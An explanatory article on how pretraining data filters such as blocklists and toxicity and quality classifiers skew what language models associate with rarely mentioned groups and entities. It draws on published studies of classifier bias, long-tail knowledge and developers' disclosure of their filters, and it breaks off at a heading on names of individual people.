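# How filtering pretraining data skews what AI models associate with rarely mentioned people and concepts

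## What do pretraining filters do, and what is a skewed association?

The first and longest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. Later training, called post-training, turns this base model into an assistant. Image generators go through a similar first stage on pictures with captions. Both kinds of model learn statistical patterns from the corpus, including which words, traits and situations tend to go with a given name or group of people.

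Before training a model on web text, developers run filters, which are rules or models that decide which documents stay in the corpus, to remove pornography, abuse, dangerous instructions and junk. Filters rarely remove text evenly. If a filter removes a larger fraction of the everyday writing that mentions a small religious community than of the hostile writing, hostile writing makes up more of what the model learns about that community, even though nobody added any. Rarely mentioned people and concepts are especially vulnerable to this because a few hundred deleted pages can be most of the text about them.

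### Why developers filter, and with what

Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive held around 250 billion pages by late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl among that model's sources and says the training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A token is a word or a piece of one.

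A lot of this material is useless. The most frequent 13-token sequences in the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, included strings such as rows of dashes, which appeared 11 million times. Training on such text wastes computing power. Other pages are illegal to hold, or toxic. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual definition of toxic language as language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A newer reason for filtering is to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. Anthropic has described using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, on the grounds that methods for making a finished model forget such things often fail or damage its other abilities. OpenAI did something similar for biosecurity in an open-weights model, according to Fortune's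 *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025).

The filter that needs the least computation is a blocklist, which removes any document or sentence containing a listed word. Google's researchers used one to make C4, a widely studied web corpus from 2020, and dropped every page with a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A blocklist doesn't account for how a word is used, and the team that built RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, warned that such lists remove legal and medical pages along with pornography.

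A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score text for hateful, abusive or sexual content. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Many of these classifiers are very simple, often little more than a weighted count of words, because they have to run over billions of pages.

Quality classifiers score text by how closely it resembles a reference collection, not by whether it is harmful. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one with Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and keeps the paragraphs that the model predicts well. Resemblance to Wikipedia is a stand-in for quality, and not an obviously good one. Albalak and colleagues point out that "high quality" has no settled definition for pretraining data, and that the builders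 of RefinedWeb and of Dolma, another open corpus, did not use a quality classifier.

Developers can also filter pages by web address. RefinedWeb's builders dropped all pages from a list of blocked websites and any page whose address contained certain words. Alternatively, developers can include only hand-picked sources. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books with no further filter. OpenWebText, an open corpus, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Subjects that Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's users neglect are rare in such a corpus from the start.

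In practice, developers use these tools in sequence. Wang and colleagues give the usual order as quality filtering, duplicate removal, then toxicity filtering. A document reaches the model only if it passes every filter.

### From a score to a decision

Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into a function $v(x)$ that scores document $x$ and a mechanism that selects documents based on their scores. For a toxicity classifier, the mechanism is normally a threshold $t$ that someone has to choose. The filter removes $x$ if $v(x) \geq t$ and keeps it otherwise. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, set $t = 0.8$ for two of the classifiers they tried, following earlier work.

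Take four documents with invented scores and a threshold of 0.8:

| Document | Toxicity score | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post threatening a neighbour's family | 0.95 | removed | none |
| Leaflet on checking breasts for lumps | 0.83 | removed | false positive |
| Polite essay claiming that an ethnic group is dishonest by nature | 0.35 | kept | false negative |
| Bread recipe | 0.02 | kept | none |

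A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and a false negative is an unwanted one that it keeps. No threshold classifies all four documents correctly, because the classifier ranks the leaflet as more toxic than the essay. Raising $t$ to 0.9 keeps both, and lowering it to 0.3 removes both. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other and also changes the trained model.

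Some developers add randomness to the cut-off. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 drew a random number for each document and kept the document if that number exceeded one minus its quality score. Most of the documents it kept had high scores, but it also kept some that were unlike the reference collection. Albalak and colleagues consider this a sensible precaution because no reference collection contains every kind of good writing. They also note that simple rules, unlike quality classifiers, almost always have a hard cut-off.

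When a filter's false positives cluster on certain subjects or kinds of writing, they can distort what the corpus conveys about people. If they were spread evenly, the filter would remove some text but leave the proportions about the same.

### Entities, contexts and associations

Here, an entity is a person, group, place or concept that documents mention. A context is the kind of text the mention appears in, such as news, daily life, pornography or abuse. An association is how strongly a corpus or model links the entity with a context, trait or feeling.

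Researchers can measure an association in a corpus by counting, for example by finding what share of an entity's mentions appear in abusive text. To measure an association in a model, they have to train the model and then test it, for instance by having it complete sentences about the entity and comparing the results with those of a model trained on other data. This is much more expensive, so there is much more evidence about corpora than about models. A shift in the counts makes a shift in the model plausible but does not establish it.

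A skewed association is one that differs from the association in the unfiltered corpus because the filter kept some contexts more than others. Say that an unfiltered corpus mentions the small religious community 100 times, 80 times in ordinary writing and 20 times in abuse. Here are three filters it might meet:

| Filter | Ordinary mentions left | Abusive mentions left | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
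| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Removes half of everything | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Removes half of the ordinary mentions and a quarter of the abusive ones | 40 | 15 | 27% |
| Removes 4 ordinary and 15 abusive mentions | 76 | 5 | 6% |

The filter that removes half of everything makes mentions of the community rarer but does not skew the association. The next one skews the association towards abuse. The last one also produces a skewed association by this definition, but in the direction the developer wanted. So "skewed" means different from the unfiltered web, which does not portray anybody fairly itself. Whether a particular skew does harm is a separate question.

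Critics of filtering make three complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that an entity gets fewer mentions. The second, the complaint about skew, is that its remaining mentions come in a different mix of contexts. The third is that text written by a community's own members goes missing. Members of the religious community may post mostly about football and never name their faith. If a filter deletes those posts, the number of mentions and the mix of contexts stay the same, but the model sees less of how these people write. Albalak and colleagues give the real example of strict filters for English, which can remove text in African American English, the varieties of English spoken in many Black communities in the United States, because language detectors have trouble recognising them.

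The literature often blurs the difference between how a text is written and whom it mentions. Wang and colleagues, for example, report in a single sentence that detoxifying training data marginalises both dialects and mentions of minority identities. A count of how many mentions of women a filter removes, such as the one in the experimental half of Stranisci and Hardmeier's paper, is direct evidence of scarcity, but it is evidence of skew only if someone also checks which contexts the lost mentions came from.

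### What developers disclose about their filters

In the other half of their paper, Stranisci and Hardmeier survey how developers of English language models describe their filtering. They started from six public leaderboards of model performance and safety, collected the technical reports for the highly ranked models, and followed the references in those reports. They sorted the methods in the resulting 55 reports into eight strategies, counting deliberate selection of sources as a form of filtering. A model can fall under several strategies.

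| Strategy | What the developers do | Examples | Models listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT, RoBERTa | 7 |
| Document seeding | Choose web pages by a rule of thumb, such as Reddit upvotes | GPT-3, MPT-7B | 5 |
| Quality-based | Keep text that resembles a reference collection | GPT-3, Gopher | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a model scores as harmful | Qwen, Dolma | 4 |
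| Rule-based | Remove text that matches a blocklist or other rule | C4, Falcon | 3 |
| Blocked websites | Remove pages by address | Falcon | 1 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Involve people in choosing or labelling data | BLOOM, LaMDA | 3 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 | 4 |

Ten further models, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, appear under "not mentioned", more than under any of the eight strategies. That label describes only what a report contains, so the developers may still have filtered their data. The label is also disputable in at least one case, because Albalak and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report as an example of filtering by word list.

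Stranisci and Hardmeier divide the history of pretraining filters into three phases. Developers of the first models, such as BERT, paid no attention to harmful content in the corpus. A second group adopted explicit filters and published them; C4's makers released both the filtered and the unfiltered version for comparison. Recent developers mostly describe their filters in general terms and publish neither their code nor their results. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content. The paper credits the change between the first two phases to a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, which cannot be quite right because C4 came out in 2020. The later decline in disclosure does not depend on that explanation, and the paper names exceptions to the decline, including Dolma.

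*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index changed many of the questions and added new companies, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before.

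The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must describe on the official form how they remove illegal content. Insults, most pornography and badly written web pages are legal, so a developer can complete that part of the form without mentioning the filters most likely to skew an association. The form also has an optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A" for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has "Not applicable" there.

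The answers on illegal content are brief. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the data cleaning for its Claude 5.5 models as "including deduplication and classification". Google writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that the process for the Gemini 3 Pro family "may involve" filtering pornographic or violent content. That is vaguer than the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which says the process "involves, on a case-by-case basis" such filtering. None of the three companies gives a threshold, a word list or the amount of text removed.

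The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has been grading these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 of them and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. Apertus, from the publicly oriented Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+, which shows that the form allows a good answer. The grades cover the whole summary, including copyright, so readers can learn little from them about filters in particular. But the lab's objection to wording such as "may use" also applies to filters, because a reader cannot tell whether the company filtered the data for that model.

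Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. So outsiders cannot determine which mentions of a person or group passed the filters used for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Existing measurements come from corpora with published filters, such as C4 and Dolma, and from filters that researchers have rebuilt and run on Common Crawl.

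## How does removing text change what the remaining text says about an entity?

The mix of contexts in which an entity appears after filtering depends only on the original mix and the fraction of mentions the filter keeps in each context. The same calculation therefore works for a blocklist, a toxicity classifier or a quality classifier.

### The retention formula

Suppose that an unfiltered corpus mentions an entity $N$ times and that a share $p_c$ of those mentions falls in context $c$. The retention rate $r_c$ is the fraction of the mentions in that context that the filter keeps. The filter then leaves $N p_c r_c$ mentions in context $c$. Dividing this by the number it leaves in all contexts together gives the context's new share, $q_c$:

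$$q_c = \frac{N p_c r_c}{\sum_k N p_k r_k} = \frac{p_c r_c}{\sum_k p_k r_k}$$

The denominator is the entity's overall retention rate, $\bar{r}$, so $q_c = p_c \times r_c / \bar{r}$. A context gains share if the filter keeps a larger fraction of it than of the entity's mentions overall, and loses share if the fraction is smaller. If all contexts have the same retention rate, $r_c / \bar{r}$ is 1 and the mix stays the same, no matter how much text the filter removes.

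For any two contexts $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\frac{q_a}{q_b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b} \times \frac{r_a}{r_b}$$

Only the ratio of the rates at which a filter keeps hostile and friendly mentions affects the mix. When filters are applied in sequence, these ratios multiply. If three filters in a row each keep 90% of the hostile mentions that reach them and 70% of the friendly ones, together they keep 73% of the hostile mentions and 34% of the friendly ones. This more than doubles the ratio of hostile to friendly mentions. A developer who knew the rates could undo the skew by giving each kept mention a weight of $1/r_c$ in training, where $r_c$ is the fraction of mentions kept in context $c$, except in contexts where the filter had kept nothing.

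### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an entity is mentioned 10,000 times in the unfiltered corpus, and a developer tries a strict filter and a loose one.

| Context | Unfiltered | Strict: rate | Strict: mentions left | Loose: rate | Loose: mentions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 5,000 (50%) | 10% | 500 (18%) | 84% | 4,200 (58%) |
| News and law | 2,000 (20%) | 80% | 1,600 (56%) | 99% | 1,980 (28%) |
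| Sexually explicit | 2,000 (20%) | 2% | 40 (1%) | 5% | 100 (1%) |
| Hostile, without slurs | 1,000 (10%) | 70% | 700 (25%) | 91% | 910 (13%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 28% | 2,840 | 72% | 7,190 |

The strict filter removes 300 hostile mentions, so a developer who counted only hostile text would see an improvement. But hostile text grows from 10% to 25% of what the corpus contains about the entity, because the filter also removes nine tenths of the writing about daily life. Daily-life mentions outnumbered hostile ones five to one before filtering, but afterwards there are 700 hostile mentions and only 500 about daily life. A filter that reacts to vocabulary, like the classifier that scored a medical leaflet as more toxic than a bigoted essay, could produce removal rates like these.

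The loose filter mainly removes the explicit text. It also raises the hostile share slightly, from 10% to 13%, but almost all of that rise is unavoidable because removing one context always raises the shares of the others. A perfect filter that deleted only the 2,000 explicit mentions would leave 1,000 hostile mentions out of 8,000, or 12.5%.

Both filters cut the explicit share from 20% to about 1%. If the entity is a group of people whom pornographic websites mention constantly, this corrects an association that few developers would want in a model, but the strict filter also adds a distortion.

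### Comparing an entity with the rest of the corpus

The share $q_c$ describes one entity by itself. To find out whether an entity is unusually close to a context, researchers compare it with everything else in the corpus, often using pointwise mutual information (PMI). Pick a mention at random. Let $P(e)$ be the chance that it concerns entity $e$, $P(c)$ the chance that it falls in context $c$, and $P(e,c)$ the chance of both. Then

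$$\text{PMI}(e,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(e,c)}{P(e)\,P(c)}$$

$P(e,c)/P(e)$ is the share of the entity's mentions that occur in context $c$, and PMI compares it with the context's share of the whole corpus. PMI is zero when the two shares are equal and rises by 1 each time the ratio of the first to the second doubles.

In the example, suppose hostile text makes up 2% of all mentions of all entities. The entity's hostile share of 10% then gives a PMI of $\log_2(10/2)$, about 2.3. If the strict filter raises the corpus-wide share to 3% and the entity's to 25%, the PMI rises to about 3. If the filter instead raised every entity's hostile share by the same factor, the corpus-wide share would be about 5% and the PMI would stay at 2.3, even though the entity's hostile share would still have risen from 10% to 25%. So a stable PMI does not mean that the filter left the entity's portrayal unchanged.

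PMI also exaggerates links for rare entities. An entity mentioned once, in a context that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, gets a PMI of about 10 with that context, even if the pairing is a coincidence.

Counts of this kind predict reasonably well what simple models learn. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) examines word embeddings, an older type of model that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. In 20 years of New York Times articles, a version of PMI that sets negative values to zero accounted for about 73% of the variation in the associations that the embeddings had learned. PMI was much worse at identifying which documents were responsible. In a Wikipedia corpus, deleting the ten documents that PMI ranked as most responsible for a gender stereotype reduced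 the measured stereotype by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten picked out by the paper's own method.

### Why rarity matters

$N$ cancels out of the formula, so the expected shares are the same for an entity with 10,000 mentions and one with 100. But retention rates are averages, and the results for a rare entity can be far from average. With 100 mentions in the same proportions as before, the strict filter leaves about 28. The standard error of a 25% share is then

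$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{28}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the entity with 2,840 mentions left. Two equally obscure entities could easily end up with hostile shares of 17% and 33% after passing through the same filter. For an entity with only ten mentions, five of them about daily life, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that no daily-life mention survives at all.

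These figures optimistically assume that the filter decides on each mention separately. Seven hostile mentions out of 28 might all come from one blog. If so, adding that blog to a list of blocked websites would cut the hostile share of the remaining mentions from a quarter to zero.

Filters may also make more mistakes about rare entities, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on text with names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. The program that searched for the names missed 10 to 13% of mentions and was more likely to miss rare names. Finding names is a different task from scoring toxicity, so this result only makes it plausible that toxicity classifiers also have more trouble with unfamiliar names. Missed mentions also make counts of rare entities less complete, so the damage from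 filtering is harder to measure.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web corpora as following steep power laws, in which a few things appear constantly and most appear infrequently. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corpus behind the open model OLMo 2 mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Even Luxembourg is mentioned far more often than an ordinary village or a minor poet.

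First names follow a similar pattern. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in several corpora, labelling each name by the gender and racial group in which it is most common. In C4, the median name in the white male group appeared about 163,000 times and the median name in the Hispanic female group about 13,000 times. C4 is filtered, but the counts do not separate the filter's effect from differences already on the web.

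### How much text a model needs

If a model needs a certain amount of text to learn anything about an entity, removing some of that text can impair what it learns even when the mix of portrayals stays the same. Most research on this concerns facts, which are easier to test than portrayals.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model in the BLOOM family answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could read background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

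The team then tested whether the documents were the cause. They deleted from C4 every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 when a question had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that when fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. An entity can be common in a corpus and still lack the context a model would need to learn a particular fact about it.

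Later studies confirm that frequency matters but differ on whether larger models need less text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia. The models got 26 to 33% of facts right when the two entities involved appeared together in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and 79 to 89% when they appeared together in more. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on rarer facts and about the same on common ones. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, also trained on Wikipedia but found that extra size helped with facts found in at least 100 passages and barely helped with rarer ones, which is nearly the opposite result. Differences between the tests may explain some of this, because the models in *From Data to Knowledge* chose from a list of answers and those in *LMEnt* had to produce the answer. No model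 in either study had more than about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the results are weak evidence of how far a commercial model's size makes up for scarce text.

Training further on the missing material may not fix the problem either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished base model on more documents. How often an entity appeared was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned the new facts about it. Models learned facts about common entities but then tended to forget them. They learned almost nothing about rare entities, and for several entities, no model learned any of the facts.

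A gradual loss of text can have an abrupt effect. Chan and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. When those sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never learned to compare the countries' areas. They first picked whichever country the corpus mentioned more, and later went by the order of the names in the question. At 0.1%, they started to compare areas after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. These percentages describe a whole task, so they can't be converted into a minimum number of mentions per entity. But the results suggest that a model with too little relevant text may fall back on a shortcut instead of partly learning the right answer.

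In the same experiments, evening out how often the corpus mentioned each country greatly weakened the models' early preference for frequently mentioned countries. Without that change, some of the preference lasted late into training, when the models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. The researchers found the same order of stages in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every stage appeared in every task.

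*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the minimum number of training images an image generator needs to imitate a person or art style. The study tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on sets of 400 people or art styles with very different numbers of training images. The generated pictures began to resemble the real person or style at between 200 and 600 training images. Applied to pictures, the strict filter in the invented example would cut a person's images from 1,000 to 284, which is inside that range. The estimate comes from comparing different people and styles, not from retraining a model with fewer images of the same person, so it assumes that all of them are about equally easy to learn.

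### How models represent rare names

Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether a first name's rarity affects how language models represent it. They put each name into the same 1,000 sentences and examined the internal representations in four early models. Representations of common names changed more with the surrounding sentence than those of rare names did. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and how similar its representations were across sentences was strong, ranging from −0.52 to −0.76.

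The paper attributed this to overfitting: the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they had appeared. That would be a danger for an entity whose few remaining mentions are hostile. Part of the argument no longer holds. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code that compared representations between layers of the networks, and once it was fixed, that comparison no longer showed a significant link with frequency. The finding that rare names vary less from sentence to sentence did not depend on the faulty code.

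Wolfe and Caliskan also reported that in BERT, the rarer names of minority groups were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This result is fragile, because it vanished in BERT with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words and was absent from the other three models with the longer list. But more mentions can also strengthen a stereotype if those mentions are stereotyped. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more closely the model linked it with family rather than career.

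### Does a changed mix change the model?

The retention formula describes the text, and a model's associations may not match it exactly. A few experiments have deliberately changed the mix of training text and measured the result.

Brunet and colleagues come closest to testing the difference between even and uneven removal. They deleted sets of documents from their two corpora, retrained the word embeddings and measured how strongly men were associated with science as opposed to the arts, and musical instruments, as opposed to weapons, with pleasant words. Only two of 36 randomly chosen sets changed the measured association significantly, compared with 38 of 40 sets chosen for their expected effect. Removing 0.07% of the New York Times articles was enough to reverse the gender association. Rare words were the most sensitive to deletions, and the test relied on a few of them, which helps explain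 why such a small deletion had such a large effect. Random deletion corresponds to equal retention rates and, consistent with the formula, it left the associations mostly unchanged.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a comparable test on OLMo 2, a modern language model. They went back to an early stage of its pretraining, changed some of the documents that came next and repeated that stretch of training. In one experiment, they found documents mentioning professions for which the model showed a gender stereotype and swapped the gender of the pronouns. This changed the text around each profession but not the number of times it was mentioned. The stereotype weakened in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model. Although a filter removes text rather than rewriting it, this is still good evidence that the mix of contexts has an effect separate from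 the number of mentions.

The effect of a real selection rule can be nearly proportional to how far it shifts a corpus's word frequencies. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked web documents by how far they brought the corpus's word frequencies towards those of seven tests of common sense and science. They kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80% and trained models on equal amounts of text from each selection. In one corpus, accuracy on those tests rose almost in a straight line as the word frequencies moved closer to those of the tests. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. The study measured test scores, not how models portray people, and the researchers designed the filter to have this effect.

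### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every mention equally, but a model may learn more from some than from others. Gottesman and colleagues found that models were more often right about frequently mentioned facts when the text named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description. Even then, frequency did not fully predict which facts the models learned. They learned some that appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times.

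Models also learn about an entity from text that never mentions it. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document in a stretch of training that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy dropped to that score only when they removed every document that mentioned either half, which meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents. The models may have learned some of the removed facts earlier in training and others from chains of related documents. In the older word embeddings, some of the articles that most influenced the link between gender and science contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

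A model that knows little about one entity can draw on what it learned about similar ones. Christoph and colleagues estimated that their models had about a 12% chance of getting a fact linking two entities right when no sentence in the corpus mentioned both. They attributed this partly to mentions their search had missed and partly to educated guesses from related facts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings about grammar. After researchers deleted every example of an unusual construction such as "a beautiful five days", models still learned it from related constructions. This doesn't always work. In another experiment, models taught invented words failed to generalise from indirect examples.

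A model may borrow from what it has learned about similar entities to fill gaps in what it knows about a rare one, which can soften a skew or spread it. If a filter removes the everyday writing about one small religious community but keeps it for similar communities, the model may fill the gap with what it learned about the others. If the filter treats all of those communities the same way, the text the model borrows from has the same skew. Rare features may also have to compete for limited room inside the network.

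## Why do toxicity classifiers flag harmless mentions of some groups?

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, pay people to label each one as toxic or harmless, and train a model to predict the labels. Both the collection and the labelling can introduce errors about particular groups. A group's name may appear mostly in abusive comments, so the classifier learns to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. The labellers may also misjudge how members of the group write.

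### Identity words in the training comments

The best-known study of the first problem is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API. It examined classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions of the classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

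These figures show what a classifier would learn if it only counted words. About 9.6% of the comments in the study's test set were toxic. If the training set was similar, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black".

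Dixon and colleagues used neural networks, which can take context into account. But a network learns to do this only if ignoring context causes errors in training, and rare words appeared in too few comments to cause many errors. "Transgender", for example, appeared in about 25 comments, or 0.02% of the total.

To measure the bias, the team put 50 identity terms into sentence templates, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. One harmless template was "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "I hate all [term]". Since only the term changes within each template, it must be the cause of any difference in error rates.

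The team then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. This reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the imbalance in the training comments caused at least part of the bias.

The sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 for toxicity, according to Jigsaw's slides on the Data Council website. A pretraining filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later Jigsaw model, built to reduce bias around words like "gay" and "lesbian", was less biased but still not free of bias.

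### The people who label the comments

Adding harmless examples doesn't help if people label them as toxic. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Tweets whose vocabulary suggested African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

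The team trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier gave a label to tweets that the crowdworkers had labelled differently.

| Collection | Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller | None (harmless) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger | None (harmless) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

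The first two rows show the well-known result. The other two show the opposite error, where the classifiers more often labeled objectionable tweets as harmless when the tweets were in white-aligned English, although "objectionable" includes spam in the larger collection. All four rows treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so they don't measure any bias in those labels.

Vocabulary is an imperfect guide to a writer's race, so the team also used tweets by people who had reported their own. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of dialect gap in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

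Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about a tweet's writer changed how annotators judged it. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets from separate groups of online workers. With no added information, workers rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't show which labels are right.

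Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black text as less toxic than other annotators did, and African American English as more toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black text were closer to the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs.

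Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) studied stereotypes more generally in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*. They asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, and then identify hate speech among 56 posts about those groups. Participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they saw in it, on an eight-point scale. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

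They also trained a classifier on 27,665 posts labelled by trained research assistants, repeating the training 100 times with different subsets. False positives and false negatives were both more common for groups whose names had weaker links with words for warmth and competence in ordinary text. This doesn't prove that the annotators' stereotypes caused the errors, because the classifier was built on BERT, which could have picked up the same stereotypes in pretraining.

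### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have adopted slurs against them as terms of pride or friendship. The same word can then be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider, and a filter usually has no reliable information about who wrote a web page.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted eight slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if a member of the group had written it and if an outsider had. They rated 15.5% of the posts as harmful if a member had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had.

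When GPT-3.5 was given only the text and a definition of harm, just 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful if a group member wrote them. Flagging every post would have given 15.5%. Perspective API and a similar classifier, Detoxify, caught less than half of the posts that were harmful if an outsider wrote them. So the study found that models both flagged harmless posts and missed harmful ones in the same material.

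The two sets of judgments concern the same sentences, so no classifier could get every case right from the text alone. Some posts did make the author's membership clear, for example by saying "some of us", but only 4 to 8% of those that the five models flagged were harmful. That figure is low partly because few of these posts were harmful to begin with. Telling the models that the author was a member and giving them worked examples helped somewhat, raising the share of Llama 2's flags that were correct from 19% to 40% across all the posts. The researchers had picked tweets that Detoxify already rated as highly toxic, so the results probably exaggerate how often classifiers flag a typical reclaimed slur.

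### Names of individual people

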